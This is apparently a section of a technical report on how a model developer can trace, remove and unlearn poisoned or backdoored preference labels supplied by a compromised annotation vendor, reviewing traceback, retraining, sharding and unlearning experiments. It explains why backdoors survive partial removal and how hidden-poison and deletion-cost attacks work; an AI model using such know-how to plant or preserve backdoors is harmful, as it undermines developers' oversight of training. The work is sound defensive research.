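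The starting point of the search also matters. When the researchers started from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified one, the same Witches' Brew attack remained fully effective. On a larger image dataset, using ten misclassified images instead of one raised precision from 49% to 67%. A developer should therefore collect several prompts that produce the bad behavior before starting the search.

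### Traceback in language models

A classifier's error is a single wrong category, but a chatbot's may be one sentence in a long response, so the investigator has to choose which part to trace. The experiments on Qwen3-8B showed how much an estimator's success can depend on that choice. Text has no exact equivalent of blurring an image, although paraphrasing a prompt might serve the same purpose.

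Recent work tests traceback on models closer to those that vendors help train. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses gradients of a model's internal representations and tests three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers mixed a small set of examples that taught harmful content, a backdoor or contaminated knowledge into a large set of benign ones, then tested whether attribution methods could find the bad examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) studies how to trace a loss of safety back to training data.

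*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to associate its responses with tags that identify the responsible dataset, and reports accurate tracing across several stages of training. However, the tags have to be in place before training, and they are only as accurate as the records used to assign them. If S's workers used V's accounts, the model would learn to attribute their labels to V.

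Reinforcement learning adds another step, because the main model isn't trained directly on the preferences used to train its reward model. The developer would first have to trace the bad output to the scored answers that reinforced it, and then trace those scores to preferences in the reward model's training data. Errors in the first search would carry over into the second.

### What a vendor tag adds

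Even a record that names only the vendor makes the search much easier. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that groups training data by source, trains a model with and without each group, and discards a group if the model performs better on trusted test data without it. This requires one retraining per source, while testing items separately requires at least one per item. A whole group also changes the model more than a single item does, so its effect is easier to detect.

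When no trusted data exists, they split every source's data between training and testing. To judge a source, they remove its items from both halves so that it can't influence its own evaluation. In a small simulation, removing a bad source improved the model, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the source's false items were still in the test. With those items removed from the test, accuracy rose to 93%.

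The experiments used support vector machines, which are much simpler models, and the results were mixed. With ten items per source and 20% of sources compromised, filtering raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, compared with 90% for a model trained only on good data. With 50 items per source and 10% of sources compromised, filtering lowered accuracy from 86% to 83%. Wrongly discarding a good source does more harm when that source is large.

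The attacks in these experiments reduced overall accuracy, so an ordinary test could detect them. A backdoor requires a different test, most obviously the prompts that exposed the bad behavior. Suppose 16 firms supplied the 400,000 labels and one of them is responsible. The developer could retrain 16 models, each without one firm. Or it could leave out eight firms, check whether the behavior persists, and keep halving the list of suspects, which would take only four models. Halving assumes that only one firm is responsible and that a model trained on half the data would still learn the behavior.

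Tags also reduce false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent labels would produce about 400 false alarms across 400,000 labels. A test with the same error rate for firms would wrongly flag at least one of the 16 in fewer than 2% of investigations.

A coarse tag is still useful when finer records fail. In the invented example, S's 1,200 missing labels all carry V's name, so randomly sampling V's labels would find them about seven times as often as randomly sampling all the labels the developer hasn't already identified.

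### Looking for suspicious labels and workers

A developer can also examine the labels without running the model. Very fast submissions, accounts with synchronized activity and passages that recur across supposedly independent workers are all reasons to investigate. A worker also warrants investigation if they nearly always prefer the first answer, or do well on recognizable test questions and badly elsewhere. Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, workers may draft text elsewhere and paste it in, or copy a template from the guidelines.

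Trusted relabels provide a more direct check. Suppose an expert picks the better of two answers 95% of the time and an honest worker does so 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%

of pairs. Someone who answers at random agrees with the expert only half the time, and 30 relabels would usually expose them. A saboteur who reverses 5% of otherwise honest answers still agrees on 74.3%. Even with 1,000 relabels, a standard test at the 5% significance level would miss that difference almost half the time, and many workers never produce 1,000 labels.

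Such checks also tend to rely on honest people being more consistent than they are. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same people had rated identical or similar material. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated two versions of essentially the same dangerous request 100 and 0 for harm.

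In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point harm scale than the more consistent half did. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a vendor couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

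The study was not about misconduct, but someone looking for sabotage might see erratic workers whose ratings lean toward permissiveness and conclude that they were trying to weaken the model's safety training. Removing their ratings would change what the model learns about harm, even if nobody had tampered with anything. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

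The reported figure of 36% inconsistent comparisons in PluriHarms probably overstates the problem. It includes every comparison in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, but more than half of the comparisons involved prompts that really did differ in harmfulness. Where the prompts were equivalent, 16.7% of comparisons differed by more than 30 points, which is still enough to make a contradiction weak evidence of bad faith. A developer should compare S's workers with other firms' workers on the same prompts, and have both groups rate some items twice.

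### How many labels to re-check

The invented example assumes that S manipulated every label it touched, but a real developer would have to find out. It could draw a random sample from the 4,800 labels it has traced to S and have trusted experts examine them. If a share p of the labels is manipulated, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). If an expert recognizes only a fraction d of the manipulated labels they review, p × d replaces p in this formula.

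| Share manipulated | Sample if experts recognize every manipulated label | Sample if they recognize one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 5% | 59 | 598 |
| 20% | 14 | 149 |

The task is harder than the middle column suggests. A sample of 299 at a 1% rate would contain about three manipulated labels. If honest workers choose the wrong answer 20% of the time, it would also contain about 59 honest mistakes, and a single reversed preference looks the same in either case. For a backdoor, each label might be defensible on its own, and the problem might be visible only when the labels are examined together. If S manipulated the data by selecting it, as in the experiment with hidden numbers, every label in the sample could be correct.

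Finding nothing is also limited evidence that the labels are clean. Even if perfect reviewers find no bad labels in a sample of 59, almost 5% of the 4,800 labels, or about 240, could still be bad. That is close to the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor in pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues.

If the developer has an example of the bad behavior, it can use gradient scores to choose which of S's labels the experts read first. It should keep these labels separate from the random sample, because including labels chosen for being suspicious would inflate the estimated rate of manipulation.

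## Deleting the data and retraining

Once a developer has listed the suspect labels, it can "remove" them by deleting the files, by retraining from a clean checkpoint, or by training a new model from scratch. A clean checkpoint is a copy of the model saved before it trained on any affected data.

Deleting the vendor's labels doesn't change the parameters of a model already trained on them. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) notes that Britain's privacy regulator suggested in draft guidance that erasing personal data might require retraining or deleting the model. Both deleting the labels and moving them to storage that training jobs can't read keep them out of future runs. Moving them is usually better because the developer still needs them for influence estimates, traceback and testing.

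### How far back to go

The developer can't simply subtract the labels' effect from the trained model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that every training update depends on all the updates before it, so no efficient calculation recovers the earlier model from the later one. The developer can return only to a copy it saved, and which copy it needs depends on the stage of training that used the labels.

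| Where the affected labels entered | Where to restart | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Checkpoint from before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and every later stage |
| Direct preference training | Checkpoint from before that stage | That stage and every later one |
| Reward model | The reward model's starting checkpoint, and the main model's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning | The reward model, then reinforcement learning with new scores |
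| Pretraining, through synthetic text from an affected model | Last pretraining checkpoint from before that text | The rest of pretraining and all of post-training |

Retraining the reward model alone doesn't change the main model, which has already learned from the old scores. A reward model also usually starts as a copy of a language model, and if that copy had already trained on S's demonstrations, it isn't a clean starting point.

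If the developer kept no clean checkpoint from just before the affected stage, it has to use an earlier one and repeat more of the training. A developer that saved only the pretrained model would have to repeat all of post-training. One that built on another company's open-weight model can download that model again, provided its maker didn't use S too. The developer has to start from scratch only if the affected data reached pretraining and no earlier checkpoint survives. This should be uncommon because vendors' labels mostly enter after pretraining, but it could happen to a developer that pretrains on its old models' output.

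With good records, a restart can be exact. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded the order of the data, the random seeds and the learning rates during training. To remove an item, the system kept its place in the schedule but gave it zero weight. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, replays matched a separate run under the same rule in every parameter and in the optimizer's state, the running averages that guide later updates. The system has to make these records during the original run, and the tests used a single graphics card. A developer that only wants to remove bad labels doesn't need this precision, but exact replay would help an outsider check the work.

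Restarting partway through a stage rarely saves much. If m removed items are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the developer has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the pass on average, even with a checkpoint saved just before the first removed item. That is half the pass for one item and 95% for 20. When X removed a random 5% of the data from the largest model's run, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original. Because S supplied thousands of labels, the useful checkpoint is the one from the start of the stage, unless the developer trained on deliveries in the order they arrived and S's came late.

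### The gold-standard argument

Privacy researchers often call retraining without the deleted data the gold standard of unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning as producing the same distribution of models as training that never used the data. Retraining from scratch meets that definition automatically. To conclude that it also repairs the damage from a compromised vendor, the developer needs three premises:

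1. It has identified every manipulated item.
2. No derived data in the new training set carries the effect.
3. The labels that replace the removed ones are sound.

In a privacy case, the person who asks for deletion specifies the data, so the developer does not have to identify it. Bourtoule and colleagues left poisoning out of their study because they considered their guarantee far stricter than poisoning requires. That is true only if the developer has found all the manipulated data. In the invented example, the guarantee would cover the 4,800 labels that the developer found but not the 1,200 that it missed. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes that ordinary retraining is not the gold standard when some of the data has not been identified.

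A developer trying to save money could easily violate the premise about derived data by reusing the old model's synthetic demonstrations, training the new model to imitate the old one, or letting the old model grade the new one's answers. The old and new models will often share a base, and subliminal learning was strongest between models that did. The developer should instead regenerate this material with a model that S's work never influenced.

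Replacement labels can also contain the same manipulation if the new vendor hires the same subcontractor, recruits the same workers, or uses guidelines that S wrote.

### What happens when some manipulated data remains

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues tested how much of the manipulated data a developer has to find. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training photos, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. They also used PCam, a set of lymph-node scans labeled by whether they show cancer.

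One test created a backdoor by adding a small white patch to some images and giving them all the same label. Another swapped the labels of half the images in each of two similar categories, such as cats and dogs. The second test represents outsourced annotation, where a saboteur or a misleading guideline can change the labels but not the images.

Manipulated images made up 1% of the training data in the main tests, except in the cat-and-dog test, which needed 10% to give clear results. The researchers assumed that a random share α of these images had been identified, and varied α from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points. For each value, they removed the identified images, retrained from scratch, and measured accuracy on new images of the affected kind.

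Retraining had no effect on the backdoor when α was below 80%, and even at 80% it did not remove it. Deleting 80% of the 500 manipulated images still left 100 in the training data. The pattern was similar when only 0.2% of the data was poisoned, or about 100 images, so that number is evidently enough to sustain a backdoor. Retraining also performed poorly on the backdoored medical scans until α was high. With swapped labels, by contrast, accuracy improved steadily as α rose.

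The number of labels that remain explains much of the difference. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photos of cats, and 2,500 of them were labeled as dogs in the test.

| Identified and removed (α) | Images with the patch that have the attacker's label | Cat photos labeled as dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 33% |
| 80% | 100% | 17% |
| 100% | No such images remain | 0% |

Removing each mislabeled cat image helps because the training data also contains correctly labeled cats. But no clean image contains the backdoor patch, so there are no examples to contradict the attacker's label. The backdoor therefore persists until too few patched images remain for the model to learn the connection between the patch and the label.

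One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did remove the backdoor when α was low. It finds parameters that matter far more to the identified images than to the rest of the data and shrinks them, without retraining the model. With just 10% of the backdoor images identified, it restored accuracy on images with the patch. It took less than two minutes on average, compared with 50 minutes for retraining.

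The method reduced accuracy on unaffected images by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. It gave no improvement on swapped labels, and its success against the backdoor depended heavily on its settings. Goel and colleagues suggest that a backdoor relies on a few parameters, while confusion between two categories is spread across many. Their measurements support this. A few parameters were around 800 times as important to the backdoor images as to the other data, while the highest ratio for swapped labels was below 200.

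### The 1,200 labels that remain

The identified fraction in the invented example is also 80%. If the developer removes the 4,800 identified labels and retrains, 1,200 of the remaining 395,200 labels are still manipulated. If S planted a backdoor, the developer should assume that it will survive. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor. The developer would have to find about 96% of the 6,000 manipulated labels to leave fewer than that, and even that would not be a safe threshold for preference labels.

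If S instead gave the model a general bias, retraining would help, though perhaps less than the small amount of S's data left suggests. In the earlier example with 7,500 tax labels, removing 4,800 of S's leaves 1,200 manipulated labels and 1,500 sound ones. The manipulated share falls from 80% to 44%, which is still enough to do harm.

The 80% figure may not hold for language models. Goel and colleagues tested two simple manipulations on image classifiers, and all the images they marked for removal were manipulated. Post-training starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, which might make bad behavior easier or harder to instill. The reason for the result probably does apply to language models, because there is also little clean data to counteract a rare trigger in text.

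Evidence from language models is limited. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) poisoned 10% of the training data for text summarizers and tried several remedies on nine models. A method that altered the trained model recovered 85.3% of the model's original behavior, at least six points more than the alternatives, which included full retraining. Retraining may have done worse because the search for poisoned examples missed some, and the retrained models learned from them.

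A real case could also be worse than the experiments, because Goel and colleagues drew the identified images at random, and gaps in a vendor's records are rarely random. Suppose one saboteur at S wrote 300 labels for a single trigger and always worked through an account registered to V. The developer could find 80% of S's labels overall but none of those 300, so α would be zero for that backdoor.

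### Dropping everything the firm touched

The safest response is to remove every label that S could have altered, including those that experts checked and approved. Even if reviewers can prove only that 500 of the 4,800 labels are bad, the other 4,300 should also be removed. A re-check can miss bad labels that look reasonable individually, and selective removal carries a separate risk.

Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Poison*, showed that deleting only part of the data can activate an attack. An attacker plants two groups of images, one of which hides the effect of the other. The model behaves normally until someone removes the hiding group and retrains. The hiding worked at least 70% of the time with four of the six kinds of neural network they tested on CIFAR-10. The attack works even when the developer retrains from scratch, so it doesn't depend on a flaw in some shortcut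 for retraining. Although these were image classifiers, the lesson for any developer is to test a retrained model as thoroughly as a new one. If the same vendor planted both groups, removing everything it touched would remove both.

In the invented example, dropping everything from V would bring α to 1, but it would discard 45 sound labels for each of the 1,200 manipulated ones that the developer would otherwise have missed. The developer might be able to drop less, because it usually knows which order a label belongs to even when it doesn't know who wrote it. If S worked only on V's tax project, and that project delivered 9,000 labels, dropping the project would remove all 6,000 of S's labels and only 3,000 sound ones. The developer would need good evidence that S worked on nothing else.

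Removing V's data would mostly weaken the model in V's specialties. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) removed the part of a language model trained on news, which made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks. In Xiao and Aranguri's experiment, removing whole sources of preference data did not lower the mathematics score. A developer with plenty of tax labels from other firms could therefore drop V's with a modest loss in performance, but one that bought nearly all of its tax labels from V would need replacements before retraining.

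Dropping this much data over ordinary carelessness would be wasteful, since a few random errors hardly affect a reward model. The argument for dropping everything is strongest when the developer suspects sabotage but doesn't know its target.

### Relabeling and down-weighting

The developer can also have trusted people relabel S's prompts, or keep S's labels and give them less weight in training. If there is a backdoor, these choices affect the data very differently. Suppose all 6,000 of S's labels contain the same trigger, and the developer has identified 4,800 of them.

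| Treatment of the 4,800 | Sound labels with the trigger | Manipulated labels with the trigger | Manipulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0 | 1,200 | 100% |
| Halve their weight | 0 | 6,000, most at half weight | 100% |
| Relabel them correctly | 4,800 | 1,200 | 20% |

Relabeling gives the model thousands of examples of the right behavior when the trigger is present, which may be enough to outweigh the labels that the developer missed. *RapidUn* (2025) prepares data for language models in a similar way, pairing poisoned prompts with clean answers. However, no study appears to have directly compared dropping, relabeling and down-weighting on language models, so the table shows only why relabeling is promising.

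Relabeling also takes expert time, and it leaves S's choice of prompts in place. If S also wrote or selected the answers in a preference pair, an honest relabeler can only choose between those answers. For demonstrations, the relabeler should write a new answer without seeing the old one.

A preference label that is known to be flipped is easy to correct because there is only one other option. Having only two possible labels also helped in the medical scans, where a method that pushed the model away from the wrong label worked well. Reversing labels on suspicion alone is riskier. When Min and colleagues tried it, they corrected one bias but lost accuracy elsewhere.

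Down-weighting is better suited to unreliable work than to sabotage. When several people vote on the same pair and make independent errors, the best weight for someone who is right with probability q is

ln(q / (1 − q)).

A worker who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. A worker who guesses gets zero, which effectively drops their labels, and one who is right only 20% of the time gets −1.39, which effectively reverses their labels.

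The formula fails against a careful saboteur. In the earlier relabeling example, the saboteur reverses 5% of otherwise honest answers but is still right 77% of the time, so they get a weight of 1.21, or 87% of an honest worker's. Their average accuracy is a poor guide to the damage because they choose which answers to reverse.

### Sharding and separate modules

A developer can reduce the retraining needed for later removals by limiting which parts of the model each label can affect. The best-known method is Bourtoule and colleagues' SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. Each shard is divided into slices, which the developer adds one at a time, saving a copy of the model before each addition. The developer then combines the finished models' answers by vote. To remove an item, the developer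 restores the affected model to the copy saved before the item's slice was added, then retrains it from there without the item. This is exact unlearning, because the deleted item does not affect the resulting model.

The experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Deletion was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for purchase records and 2.45 times as fast for photos of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photos, deletion was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that drop to about two points. This is encouraging for post-training, which always starts from a trained model.

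SISA works best when deletions affect few shards. If the developer scattered S's 4,800 identified labels at random across 20 shards, each would contain about 240, and every model would need retraining. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) describes an improvement, grouping data that the developer is likely to delete together. In the earlier example with 16 vendors, each could have its own shard. The developer could then remove V by switching off one model, without retraining. Even S's missing labels would be confined to V's model, which the other 15 might outvote.

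The drawback is that each model learns from only one vendor. If V supplied nearly all the tax labels, the other 15 models would have few tax examples to learn from and could outvote V's model even when it was right. Paragraphs are also harder to vote on than categories. The developer could average the models' probabilities for each next word, but would have to run 16 models to write one answer. If one vendor's model generated training data for another's, the separation between vendors would no longer hold.

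Using small add-on modules, called adapters, avoids running 16 full models. In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) trained the adapters in different layers of a model in turn, adding a new slice of data each time. To delete a slice, they switch off the adapters trained on it. On Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, this method was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 51.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

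Every adapter after a deleted slice has also trained on that slice, so it must be switched off too. A developer using this method should therefore put its least trusted vendor last. If it put V first, removing V would switch off all the adapters. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduce this risk by training several copies with the slices in different orders, which takes more compute before release.

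Shi and colleagues independently trained a larger module for each source of data around a shared public model. In a test with four sources, the combined model scored an average of 47.8 across a range of tasks. A model trained jointly on all the data, with twice the computing power, scored 51.5. When the joint model used the same computing power as the combined model and half the data, it scored 46.3. Separation therefore reduced performance, but by less than SISA did on ImageNet. The modules learned from large collections of text, so the reduction could be different for modules trained on human preferences.

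*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a newer design meant to avoid this trade-off. The model has shared neurons that are always active and a pool of other neurons from which each source activates its own small subset. Facts found in only one source tend to be stored in its subset, while the shared neurons store what many sources have in common. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles, treating each as a separate source. Switching off an article's neurons removed its unique facts about as well as retraining did, and the model performed as well as a standard one on general language tests.

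Ghosal and colleagues tested facts rather than poisoned labels, and incomplete records could be a particular problem for their design. If some of S's labels were recorded as V's, the same backdoor would appear under two sources. The model might then store it in the shared neurons, and switching off S's neurons would not remove it. Sharding and separate modules also require the developer to assign each label to a source before training, so they can't help with a model that already exists.

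A saboteur may also try to increase the computing power needed for removal. Marchant and colleagues studied a system that handles most deletions with quick approximate updates and retrains fully when the accumulated error becomes too large. By planting data designed to increase that error, they reduced the number of deletions between full retrainings by 67% to 94% in tests on simple linear models. A developer that removes S's labels in one batch and retrains anyway should be little affected by this attack, but one that relies on approximate updates should keep enough computing power in reserve for a full retraining.

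## Unlearning without full retraining

If S planted a backdoor, retraining without the 4,800 identified labels would probably not remove it. The developer can instead change the trained model directly, which also takes far less computing power. Researchers call nearly every such method "unlearning", but they use the word for two different goals.

### Untraining and unlearning

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "untraining" to mean undoing the effect of particular training items, and "unlearning" to mean removing a whole behavior or concept, of which those items are only examples.

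Let D be the training data and F the items that the developer has identified, usually called the forget set. Untraining succeeds if the resulting model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained on D without F. Unlearning should produce a model that matches one trained on D without F⁺, the set of all items in D that exhibit the behavior, even though the developer has only F. The two goals are the same when F contains all of F⁺.

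Suppose all 6,000 of S's labels teach the model the same backdoor, but only 4,800 of them have been identified. Untraining those 4,800 aims for the model that would have resulted from training on the other 395,200 labels, which would still have the backdoor because 1,200 of S's labels remain. Unlearning aims for the model that would have resulted from training on just the 394,000 sound labels.

If the developer has found everything S touched, including derived data, untraining is enough. Untraining is also the right goal for careless work, because scattered errors don't produce a single behavior that a method could remove. Triantafillou and colleagues likewise classify mislabeled items under untraining and partly discovered poison under unlearning. A developer that suspects sabotage and has incomplete records therefore needs unlearning.

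But unlearning requires the developer to know which behavior to remove. S's tax labels are examples of both obeying a trigger and giving tax advice. A method that generalizes from the tax advice instead of the trigger would make the model worse at tax questions and might leave it still obeying the trigger. If the developer has no idea what S was trying to do, untraining is the only goal it can define.

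### What each method does to the model

A toy model shows how the methods differ. Its tendency to recommend an illegal deduction is a + bt, where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The loss on each item is half the squared difference between a + bt and the label. The sound labels are for prompts without the trigger and average 0, so training sets a close to 0. One percent of the labels come from S, and these are all for prompts with the trigger and have the value 1. They pull b toward 1, but a small penalty on large parameters keeps it at 0.9. Without S's labels, b would be 0.

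The simplest method is to continue training on the retained data, R:

θ ← θ − η∇L(R),

where θ stands for the parameters, η is the step size and L(R) is the average loss on R. In the example, no retained item contains the trigger, so the retained data exerts no pull on b. Only the penalty reduces b, and it does so very slowly. If some of S's labels are still in R, they hold b up. One variant adds random noise to every step. Two others change only the model's last few layers, either by continuing to train them or by resetting them and training them again.

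Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇L(F).

Gradient ascent makes the model worse at reproducing S's labels. In the example, it lowers a and b by equal amounts because both contribute to the answer when the trigger is present. When that answer reaches the correct value of 0, a is −0.45 and b is 0.45, so the model gets ordinary prompts wrong. The process doesn't stop there on its own, because each step increases the loss, which makes the next step larger. NegGrad+ limits the damage by combining ascent on F with continued training on R. It minimizes βL(R) − (1 − β)L(F), where β sets the balance between the two.

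SCRUB keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trains a student to minimize

KL(R) + L(R) − KL(F),

leaving out the weights on each term. KL measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The student stays close to the teacher on the retained data and moves away from it on the forget set. In the example, this holds a near 0 and puts most of the change into b. However, moving away from a wrong answer isn't the same as moving toward the right one, so the developer still has to decide when to stop.

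Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), the method that removed a backdoor for Goel and colleagues, starts by calculating each parameter's importance, the average squared gradient, on the forget set and on the full training data. If a parameter's importance to the forget set, I(F), is more than c times its importance to the full data, I(D), the method multiplies that parameter by

min(λ I(D) / I(F), 1).

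The developer chooses c and λ. In the example, b has an importance of 0.01 on S's labels and 0.0001 on the full data, because 99% of the items don't involve it. With c = 10 and λ = 1, the method multiplies b by 0.01, reducing it from 0.9 to 0.009. It leaves a unchanged, provided the sound labels vary enough for a to be important on them.

The calculation gives the same answer if the forget set contains only one of S's labels, because S's labels all have the same gradient. SSD can therefore work when α is very low, but only if the manipulated items depend on a few parameters that little else uses.

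Influence-based updates shift the parameters by the amount the influence formula predicts. Here the standard formula lowers b only from 0.9 to about 0.81, but recalculating the curvature without S's labels lowers it to 0. If the model fits the deleted items perfectly, their gradients are zero and the formula predicts no change. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested an update of this type on an image classifier that fit its training data perfectly. After the update, the classifier still classified all 1,000 deleted photos correctly, whereas one retrained without them got 93.4% right.

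### Eight methods with all the poison identified

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB, SSD, and continued training with its three variants. They gave each method the full list of poisoned items, so α was 1 throughout, and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They used ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photos, and GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive.

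They used four kinds of poison, which made up about 1.5% of the training data in the main tests:

- Indiscriminate poison lowered the image classifier's accuracy in general.
- Targeted poison made the image classifier misjudge one chosen photo.
- Backdoor poison made GPT-2 misjudge reviews that mentioned Disney.
- Gaussian poison added faint random noise to the inputs of both models. It was harmless but left a trace that the researchers could measure.

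No method removed all four. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on new photos after indiscriminate poisoning and ten further passes over the data. Random guessing would score 10%.

| | 750 poisoned photos | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Continued training | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Continued training, last layers only | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
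| Last layers reset and retrained | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Noisy training, NegGrad+ or gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Plain continued training recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. SCRUB recovered half to three-quarters, so Pawelczyk and colleagues are too harsh when they write that it fails completely against this poison. Changing only the last layers made the damage worse.

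Continued training did little against the other kinds of poison. Gradient ascent partly removed the targeted and Gaussian poison from the image classifier but lowered its accuracy by well over ten points. The targeted results cover only a minority of the photos the researchers tried, because the attack itself failed on about 70% of them.

None of the six methods tested on GPT-2 removed its backdoor. Resetting the last three layers reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews to zero, probably because the model could no longer write a usable answer. The GPT-2 result is the closest to a vendor's sabotage because it involves a language model, a trigger and wrong labels.

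### The membership test and the Gaussian test

Researchers often check unlearning with a membership test, which uses the model's loss on an item to predict whether the item was in the training data. Most of the methods appeared to pass such a test on the image classifier, but this was poor evidence that the data's effect was gone. When Pawelczyk and colleagues set the test to raise few false alarms, it could not reliably identify training items even before unlearning.

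The Gaussian poison allowed a more sensitive test. The researchers had saved the noise vector ξ that they added to each photo. For each of these photos they calculated

⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original, clean photo, and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise has left no trace in the model, this number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noisy photos shifts the mean. In one run, the shift was 0.346 before noisy continued training and 0.234 afterwards, so about two-thirds of it remained.

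The next table gives the share of noisy photos the test detected when it was set to flag 1% of clean cases by mistake. A model with no trace of the noise would score 1%.

| Method | Noisy photos detected | Accuracy on new photos |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8% | – |
| Continued training | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Continued training, last layers only | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| Last layers reset and retrained | 2.6% | 88.8% |
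| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Noisy continued training | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Retraining | 1.0% | 89.9% |

Noisy training did best here, but the result didn't transfer well to GPT-2. When noise was added to 2.5% of the reviews, noisy training removed most of the trace but cut accuracy to 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining.

A developer should read these failures narrowly. The trace was already faint, and the noise never changed what the model did. Failing the Gaussian test shows that a model differs from a retrained one, which matters if someone has a legal right to deletion, but it doesn't show that a harmful behavior has survived. Both tests measure only untraining, so neither provides any information about the 1,200 labels the developer never identified.

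### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned items shift a model's parameters much further than the same number of ordinary items, so 10% of the original training compute isn't enough to reverse the shift. In their test with logistic regression on image features, removing 384 poisoned items changed the parameters much more than removing 384 random ones.

They also suggest that poison moves the model perpendicular to the gradients of the clean data, so continued training on clean data can't undo the shift, just as it couldn't lower b in the small example. They found this pattern in a linear regression on 10,000 artificial items.

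Both tests used models far simpler than a neural network, and the second explanation doesn't fit all of the paper's own results. The linear regression test used indiscriminate poison, yet continued training repaired most of the damage that this kind of poison did to ResNet-18. The network may have regained its accuracy without returning to the weights it would have had without the poison. If the explanation holds for backdoors in large models, an effective method has to use the manipulated items, which would be another reason for a developer to quarantine S's labels instead of destroying them.

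### Removing triggers from image classifiers

The case for unlearning is much stronger when the poison has a recognizable trigger and the developer has found only some of it. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improves SSD for this situation. It changes how SSD measures importance, so that fewer parameters look unimportant for the clean data by accident. It also provides a way to choose the threshold c when the amount of poison is unknown. The search lowers c step by step, altering more of the model each time, until the number of identified photos given the attacker's label falls below 20% of its original value. The target isn't zero because some of these photos do belong to the attacker's category, and the model would have to misclassify them to reach zero.

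The table shows accuracy on photos that contain the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained without poison. The figures for all but the poisoned models are averages over tests in which the researchers had identified between 10% and 100% of the poison.

| Model and trigger | Poisoned model | Retrained without the identified poison | Potion | Accuracy lost on ordinary photos, in points |
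|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks on CIFAR, fixed patch | 18.2% | 40.7% | 93.7% | 1.4 |
| Vision transformer, fixed patch | 12.6% | 25.8% | 97.3% | 0.5 |
| Vision transformer, patch in a random corner | 56.3% | 65.4% | 97.7% | 1.6 |
| Vision transformer, wave pattern over the photo | 14.3% | 26.2% | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| Vision transformer, fixed patch, 1,000 categories | 11.0% | 39.8% | 70.8% | 0.4 |

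Potion beat retraining in every row. It still reached 68% on the CIFAR tests when only one poisoned photo had been identified, though one photo helped little against the wave pattern and not at all against the moving patch.

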